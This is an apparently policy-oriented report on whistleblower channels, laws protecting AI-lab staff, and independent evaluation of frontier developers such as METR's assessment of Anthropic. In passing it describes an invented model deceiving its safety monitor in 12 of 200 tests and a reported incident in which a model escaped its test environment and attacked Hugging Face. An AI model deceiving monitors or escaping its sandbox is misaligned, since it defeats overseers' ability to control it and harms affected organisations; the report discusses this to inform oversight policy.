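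Outsiders can't make even this judgment when a company publishes no figures. All nine companies in the index scored 0 for measuring how well their channels work. AIWI recommends tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and whistleblowers' satisfaction. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so companies don't have to keep such figures secret. A small AI company may need to combine figures from several years or give ranges, because "one report about the new model in May" could identify the person who made it.

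Another bad sign is when investigators answer to someone who might be the subject of the complaint. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that reports under its planned procedure would end up with the Chief AI Officer, among others. An engineer who thinks that officer approved an unsafe model would need another route. Anthropic's 2025 policy redirects complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but to another executive. At OpenAI, misconduct investigators take their findings to "the appropriate manager", and the policy does not specify who that is when the complaint is about the chief executive. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the published policy lists neither among its examples.

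Finally, staff may be unsure whether they are allowed to put a safety fact in a report. If the engineer's results belong to a restricted project and no one in Compliance is on its access list, she could reasonably worry that her report would break the rules. A company can settle this by writing into every project's instructions that reporting a risk through the channel never violates the project's access rules. It also needs to clear at least one investigator for each project in advance, so that whoever receives her report is allowed to open the test results.

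## Taking a concern outside the company

An employee whose internal report leads to no action may want to tell someone outside the company, and her contract will usually seem to forbid it. Laws in the US, the UK and the EU override parts of that contract. They mostly protect confidential reports to officials and give much less protection to someone who talks to a journalist. How they apply depends on where she works, what she signed and what she knows, so a general explanation can't replace advice from her lawyer.

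### What a contract can't forbid

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in force since August 2011, forbids anyone to hinder a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

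In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. Their letter alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any whistleblower award. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

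The complaint does not depend on OpenAI having enforced those terms. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality form, although it knew of no one who had stayed silent because of it. But the rule covers only possible securities violations. These might include a false statement to investors about a model that could help someone build a weapon, but not the danger itself.

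Trade-secret law has a wider exception. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, in force since May 2016, an employee is immune from trade-secret claims if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could show the attorney general part of a training recipe if it helped to prove the violation, but copying the whole project folder would make it harder to claim that this was her only purpose. The immunity doesn't cover breaking into files, and the Act's text mentions immunity from trade-secret claims but not from breach-of-contract claims.

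The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets most private-sector employees act together over their working conditions. It does not cover supervisors or independent contractors. Engineers who jointly protest unsafe working hours have a good claim to its protection, but their claim is weaker if they warn that a model may harm strangers, because that complaint is not about their own jobs. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer can break the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. But the board's majority changes with the presidency, and new majorities often overturn earlier rulings.

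Since January 2022, separation agreements in California can't stop employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, and employers must give them at least five business days to consult a lawyer. Some people leaving OpenAI reportedly had seven days, which would only just meet that minimum. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code also bars company rules that prevent employees from reporting suspected lawbreaking to a government agency.

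In the UK, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, in force since July 1999, voids any term of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure can qualify if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. The section also covers former workers and many agency staff.

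DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore can't stop a London researcher from telling the appropriate regulator that a model is likely to injure people. It may still cover a statement that Google's contract with the Pentagon is immoral, because that is an opinion and reveals no danger of the kind the act lists. Sofia Liguori's remark that stating facts isn't criticizing is close to the legal distinction, but the facts must concern wrongdoing or danger. A worker who goes to the press must meet stricter conditions. Usually, she must first have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

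### California's SB 53

These general laws protect reports of lawbreaking better than reports of danger. California tried to narrow that difference with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives new rights to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. She may also report a breach of the act's own rules, such as its ban on misleading safety statements. In either case, she needs only reasonable cause for her belief.

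SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Other employees keep their older right to report suspected lawbreaking, which now includes breaches of SB 53.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes an almost certain risk that a model will cause 20 deaths, but may cover a small risk that it will cause 5,000, if a court considers that risk material.

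SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. A dismissed employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and when deciding whether to issue one, it must consider the effect on colleagues who might also want to speak. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the fines are a weaker deterrent than the employee's lawsuit. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with $1 million for other violations of the act.

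Earlier drafts protected many more people. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traced amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, that excluded contractors, board members and employees without safety roles. A California State Assembly bill analysis also lists the removal of contractors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had warned that insiders could reveal proprietary information. He also said that if too many people had protection, more would use it unfairly. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

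SB 53 limits the risk to trade secrets because it protects only reports made to officials or people inside the company, and it exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. San Francisco Public Press pointed out that federal aviation, car and rail safety laws already protect contractors.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a foreseeable risk, so she can speak before anyone is hurt. The same article says the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that definition determines who counts as a covered employee and what the company must report, not which risks the employee can raise. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". This overstates the legal test, but an engineer who has to estimate whether a failure could injure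 51 people may well feel that way.

It is also unclear which employees the act covers. The Institute for Law & AI says a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The list of covered companies is uncertain too, because the act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies often keep their training compute secret. In January 2026 the institute said that xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers. An employee may therefore have better evidence than any outsider that the law applies to her employer.

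### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower protections. The law firm Davis Polk counts this among its notable differences from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original had a whistleblower section covering contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as employees.

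AI staff in New York still have protection under Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which lawmakers broadened in January 2022. It covers employees and many individual contractors who report a practice to a public body, if they reasonably believe the practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that such a danger can include significant harm to a single person. Employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first.

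Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, was signed in July 2026 and follows California's law more closely. It uses the same definition of a covered employee and the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It protects reports to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the attorney general, but it lacks California's rule on the burden of proof and creates no new right to sue. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to BillTrack50, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later, so employees can't report breaches of them until 2028.

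The Illinois act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from freedom-of-information requests any employee report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rights are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers something else. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but an employee who wants her report kept confidential might still ask a lawyer about it.

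As in New York, the older general law may help her more. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to BillTrack50, SB 315 also amended that law to cover reports of violations of the new act. But the largest US frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the broader laws of New York and Illinois cover only a minority of the people who build the models.

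### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees across the US who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues report that it was still a proposal in August 2026. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment would also cover contractors. Both proposals would bar employers from keeping these cases out of court through arbitration agreements signed before the dispute.

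Other bills could weaken state protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing Grassley's protections, a safety engineer in California could lose her right to report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. General state whistleblower laws might survive, depending on the federal law's wording.

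### Reports under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, but people who used it in its first eight months could not rely on Article 87.

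The directive covers contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It protects reports of legal breaches rather than of danger in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the law. New York protects warnings of danger whether or not the conduct is illegal.

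An employee may also go public if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. If the danger to the public is imminent, she may go public at once. These rights are much less certain to help an engineer in San Francisco. She can send a report to Brussels, but a California court would not necessarily apply the directive if her employer dismissed her for it.

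### The gap in protection

A California employee's rights depend heavily on her job and on whether the company has broken a law. Suppose a model fails a dangerous-capability test. The company might unlawfully hide the failure, or it might publish the result accurately and launch the model anyway, which breaks no rule. The table shows who could safely tell the attorney general in each case.

| Who reports | The company unlawfully hides the failure | The company publishes the failure and launches |
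|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Protected | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic |
| Employee in the sales department | Protected | Probably not protected |
| Contractor who ran the test | Not protected, unless a court treats him as an employee | Not protected, with the same exception |

The Institute for Law & AI says frontier companies often use contractors to run safety evaluations and to try to break a model's safeguards. A contractor may therefore know the most about a safety failure. California's SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or independent evaluation organizations from retaliation, so a company could drop an evaluator who spoke to the state.

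Even the safety engineer may not be protected if the danger she reports is serious but limited. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, as one did in July 2026. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her if she had warned the government. Under SB 53, she would have needed reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, which is a hard standard to meet for someone predicting a break-in at one company.

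Grassley's bill uses the standard "substantial and specific danger", which US law has applied to federal employees for decades. Companies can object that the phrase is vague, and that an employee who has lost an argument about a launch could use it to call in the government. Some employees probably would, but a mistaken report to an official harms the company far less than a mistaken post on social media.

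### One failed test, six routes

In this invented case, an engineer on the safety team of a large San Francisco company finds that the company's new model deceived its monitor in 12 of 200 tests. The company promises in its published safety framework to test for such deception. In its public report on the model, the company leaves out the result and says the model met all safety requirements. Her manager calls the result preliminary and won't discuss it further.

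She first has to consider whether the omission is unlawful. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and forbids misleading statements about such risks. If the framework treats deceiving a monitor as a step toward loss of control, she has good reason to suspect a violation. The company could answer that the test was a trial run outside the formal assessment, and that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The company may also redact trade secrets, but it must describe and justify any redaction, and this report mentions none. She doesn't have to settle the question, because the law requires only reasonable cause.

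A lawyer is the safest person for an employee to tell first. Trade-secret immunity covers a confidential disclosure to a lawyer for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law, and the lawyer has a duty to keep the employee's secrets. The employee needs her own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company. Her lawyer can tell her which documents she may keep and help her write a report that leaves out the company's training method.

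The first recipient listed in SB 53 is California's attorney general. The engineer could send him the framework, the public report and the test result, with a page explaining the discrepancy. She could report both the suspected violation and the danger itself. The violation is easier to support, because she can show that the result is missing from the public report but can only estimate the possible casualties. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if he decides the company broke no rule, he has no clear mandate to act on the danger.

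An employee can also report to the SEC if the company made similar claims to investors. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in a case with more than $1 million in penalties. The main federal law against retaliation for such reports is the Dodd-Frank Act. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, it has protected only people who reported to the SEC before their employer acted against them, so an engineer who had complained only to her manager would not be covered.

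Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, but the law may not protect an employee who emails one. SB 53 does not list state legislators among the people to whom she can make a protected report, and a court might not treat one member of Congress as a "federal authority". California's older law protects testimony about suspected lawbreaking before a public body that is holding an inquiry, so an invitation from a committee would put her in a stronger position. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified at a Senate hearing in September 2024 about the agreements that threatened departing employees' equity. If the company's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's have since November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects reports of suspected shareholder fraud to any member of Congress. The attorney general may also pass her report to the legislature, in which case she would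 not have to approach a politician herself.

An outside evaluator would understand the result better than most officials, and could repeat the test if the company allowed it. But an evaluator is not a government official or the employee's lawyer, so neither SB 53 nor the trade-secret immunity clearly covers the conversation. If her job includes briefing the evaluator, she can ask for written permission to discuss the missing test. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR shows why she would want it in writing. Without permission, she would be relying on the company to agree afterward that she had said nothing confidential.

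If she tells a journalist about the 12 failures, she reveals non-public information, and no US whistleblower law clearly protects a private employee who does that. California law shields reporters from contempt if they refuse to name a source, but it doesn't stop the company from searching its own access records. It would be less risky for her to suggest that the journalist compare the framework's list of promised tests with the published results. Both documents are public, and the journalist could ask the company about the missing test without knowing its result. The company might still suspect her if few people knew about the omission.

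A public post reaches the most people and gives an employee the least control over what happens next. Posting "I no longer trust our safety reports" would reveal no test result, but it would breach a non-disparagement clause if she had one. Posting "Our model deceived its monitor in 12 of 200 tests" would breach her confidentiality agreement. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may help if she calls for a new law, but this doesn't give her the right to publish the evidence. In the UK or the EU, but not in California, she might gain protection for going public after an official report had failed.

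### How staff have spoken out

The best-known warnings of 2026 were public statements. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity within this decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills (2026) interviewed him for *Scoop*. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years of working at the lab, but Coxon told Mills he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He also holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before.

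He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain by raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in a competitor, OpenAI, but his warning concerned the whole industry, so it was probably not an attempt to make those shares more valuable.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would later lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process." His quoted remarks were a forecast and an opinion. They did not reveal a secret test result or accuse the company of breaking the law. Whistleblower laws would have done little for him, and he didn't need them to make his argument. An employee with a specific finding has more useful evidence but takes a greater legal risk by publishing it.

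Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger's reply is in some ways stronger evidence than the resignation, since he was responsible for the relevant research and still worked there.

In October The Atlantic reported a resignation from OpenAI's safety team. The A.V. Club grouped it with the departure from Anthropic and said both concerned the employers' irresponsible handling of AI. A resignation gets attention partly because the employee gives something up by leaving, but an employee who leaves also loses access to the models and can't check later whether the company fixed the problem.

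Joint letters let employees speak publicly without quitting. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed one supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, and it had more than 200 signatures on its first evening of press coverage. Axios put the workforce of Google's parent company at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at under 10,000. That makes the signers about one in 1,250 employees at Google's parent and at least one in 250 at OpenAI. Most employees of Google's parent don't work on AI, so its ratio is weak evidence of opinion among Google's researchers.

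The organizers verified even the anonymous signers, so readers can trust the count even though employers can't see the names. But the organizers hold a list that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Anonymous signers also give up some influence, because a company can't tell whether it might lose its best researcher or someone it could easily replace.

Google still signed its Pentagon contract two months after the letter. Staff pressure may have had more effect at OpenAI. Curi reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company toward working with lawmakers. OpenAI attributed its positions to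 how fast its technology was advancing, and people close to the companies pointed to political backlash and safety incidents, so the extent of the researchers' influence is uncertain.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers soon after these concessions. More than 1,000 people had backed the July letter on pacing AI development, and there is no public report that a company dismissed anyone just for signing it. Signing a letter that contains no secrets therefore looks fairly safe for a researcher whom companies compete to hire, but it may be less safe for a contractor whose company can decline to renew his contract.

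Nobody outside government knows how many employees have used the official routes instead. Starting January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the reports he has reviewed from covered employees.

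## Letting outsiders check without publishing secrets

An employee who reports a failed test to the attorney general takes a risk. Her company could have spared her that risk by letting an independent evaluator repeat the test. An evaluator can read material that the public can't and publish a conclusion about it. How much readers learn depends on the terms the evaluator accepted.

### How a confidential check works

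Take an invented company that says its monitors catch at least 90 percent of a model's rule violations. It doesn't want to reveal how the model or the monitors work. An evaluator could check the claim like this:

1. The two sides agree in writing on the question, the models and the records that the evaluator may open.
2. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement that also settles what it may publish. It has to settle this before it starts, because a company that has already seen a bad result has little reason to be generous.
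3. The evaluator works on the company's premises. From several thousand violations that the company planted in tests, it picks 100 at random and finds that the monitors caught 93.
4. The company reads the draft, corrects factual errors and marks passages that reveal secrets.
5. The company redacts those passages for reasons that the agreement lists. It can't change the conclusion.
6. The evaluator adds a statement describing what the company removed and whether the conclusion depends on it.

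A company can report that its monitors caught 93 of 100 randomly chosen violations without revealing anything about their design, and the result is still good evidence. If the monitors caught only 80 percent of violations overall, fewer than one in a thousand random samples of 100 would include 93 or more catches. This calculation is invalid if the company picked the 100 cases itself.

Evaluators have to keep secrets too. METR (2026) says it gives each unreleased model an animal name, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it refers to. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. New staff practice with mock questioning, and METR warns them that confirming they have no access to something also gives information away. Staff may use only public information when commenting on a company, so the public can't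 expect to learn informally what METR's reports leave out.

Companies also worry that attackers could steal their secrets from an evaluator. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models. In May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A company can reduce this danger by keeping its most sensitive records on its own computers and letting the evaluator examine them there.

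### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative public example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

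Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so its assessment relies on Anthropic's records and its staff's accounts.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

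Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR said it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

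Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is stronger here than for most safety reports, because detailed evidence of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader who can't see the missing passages can't tell which purpose each redaction served. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

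### What a reader can still infer

The published text includes figures as well as a verdict. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

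A reader can conclude that some acceleration is likely but its size is uncertain. The 80 percent figure for AI's share deserves less confidence, because it is a subjective estimate and some of the evidence for it is missing. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an honest expert who saw all of it might have reached a different number.

Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions, but its agreement would be stronger support if the finding were plainly embarrassing to the company. Anthropic sold shares to the public the same month, and news that its models are improving twice as fast could attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

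Short news reports omit most of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range and the finding's limit to well-specified tasks.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

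The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

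### A request from Parliament

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on December 4. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by December 11. He accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out showing it privately to a committee that has to scrutinize AI.

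His second request is harder to refuse, because the reason Anthropic gave applies mainly to competitors. The company could answer that a committee is less secure than an evaluator. Parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from suing an MP for revealing a secret in the chamber. A supervised reading room would reduce the risk of a stolen copy, but not the risk of an MP disclosing what they had read. Anthropic could also offer the committee a private briefing on the evidence behind METR's estimate, leaving out details that a competitor could use.

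### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's terms changed considerably from one project to another during 2026.

| Project | Access | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (May) | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
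| Test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | Company data, an interview and ten business days with the model | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misaligned models (October) | The company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic (November) | Eleven weeks with staff and internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

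The May terms come from METR's announcement, and the September terms from a note on independence by METR (2026). The October terms gave Anthropic the most power, but the company didn't use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In response to Anthropic's feedback, the reviewers adjusted minor wording, clarified some points and improved some of the methodology. They had started the review before Anthropic announced better terms, and they expected later projects to follow different rules.

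In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced new terms that give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members use company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis.

METR's projects at OpenAI were shorter and narrower. The company first planned two days on site for the Hugging Face investigation, then invited METR back twice when the data proved insufficient. METR's *Updates* also lists a later exercise, published in October, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. A short, well-defined visit exposes fewer secrets, but it is also less likely to turn up a problem that neither side thought to ask about.

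The right to redact is easier to accept if the evaluator can judge the redactions. After reviewing an Anthropic report in October 2025, METR (2025) found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version indicated them accurately. For a February 2026 report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, METR stated that it had not reviewed whether leaving that information out was appropriate. Readers of the second review therefore know that evidence is missing but have no reviewer's opinion on whether it needed to be left out.

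### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and a description of how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally due within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally due every three months. The public can't obtain either through a records request.

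SB 53 lets a company redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. But it doesn't have to routinely send the full text to anyone, so an official who wants it has to suspect that something important is missing and then find a legal way to demand it.

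New York's RAISE Act borrows most of this approach but shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the bill as the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials the most information. Signing is voluntary and is a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A European official may therefore read in full an assessment that a Californian official receives as a summary. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess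 or reduce a systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They must also normally bring in independent evaluators.

### Whether an evaluator who needs access can be independent

Critics object that an evaluator can't be independent if it needs a company's permission to work and has signed a confidentiality agreement. The company can refuse to invite it back. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. If a company can turn away a government body, it can also turn away a nonprofit. Company staff who help evaluators may also feel at risk, especially since OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact.

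Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well, since it is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments. Operational independence is harder, because a team that works at Anthropic's desks and on its computers depends on the company every day. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, noted that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight. Those questions are hard to avoid, because the same close access lets METR compare a private report with a public one.

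METR's record suggests that dependence hasn't stopped it from criticizing companies. In May 2026, it wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It faulted a staff survey for its sample size, framing and imprecise questions. Anthropic still gave METR wider access later in the year. But published criticism doesn't show what an evaluator chose to leave out, and a veto could keep a harsh review from being published at all.

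If the contract lets the evaluator publish its conclusion whatever it finds, the company can't later veto publication, though it can still refuse to hire the evaluator again. A right to disclose redactions makes it harder for the company to delete awkward evidence without readers noticing, but neither right lets readers see the evidence itself.

Even an honest evaluator can't fully replace public evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of measuring loss of control is too young for auditing in the usual sense. Auditors have no settled methods to apply, and companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers need to see the evidence to argue about what it means and develop better standards. METR's account of redacted evidence that could plausibly be interpreted in several ways supports her point.

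When the law requires an audit, a company can't avoid it by withdrawing an invitation. But the company can still choose a lenient auditor and pay it well. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from auditing and advising the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit, and approved accounts that were found to be false the next year. An audit law for AI would be stronger if it limited such payments and gave a regulator the unredacted report.

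### What leaks reveal and what reports reveal

Leaks have been better than audits at exposing what a company had no intention of describing. Reporters, not auditors, revealed OpenAI's exit terms, Astra's less visible reasoning and employees' doubts about unreleased models. An evaluator with a narrow question about benchmarks might never have asked about any of these.

Formal reports have been better than leaks at supplying both measurements and reasons to doubt them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A leaker could have produced an alarming headline from that number alone. METR published it but treated it as very loose evidence, and estimated that the company as a whole was only about two times faster. An earlier claim by Anthropic had no such check. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic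 employees 4x more productive* complained that the public had almost no details of the survey behind an apparent fourfold gain.

Companies' own reports can also disclose things no journalist had found. Anthropic's August risk report gave results for an unreleased system called Model 2. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 54.8 and 50.3 percent for two earlier models, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

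Victims sometimes disclose an incident before the company responsible does. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told Gioino and other reporters that, judging from such incidents, the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they use the models. A report can be accurate about every test and still not cover the use that causes harm.

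Leaks can expose technical details that competitors want and that formal reports usually leave out. They also tend to come from people with a grievance or a strong belief. But a company can't limit in advance what a leak covers, so a regulator who reads only official documents will miss some of what matters.

### Questions to ask of an outside report

1. **Who chose the scope?** Look for what the evaluator could not open as well as what it could. METR controlled its methods at Anthropic, but the company could decline requests, and nobody from METR tried the unreleased models. If the company chose the test cases, a good score says little about the rest.

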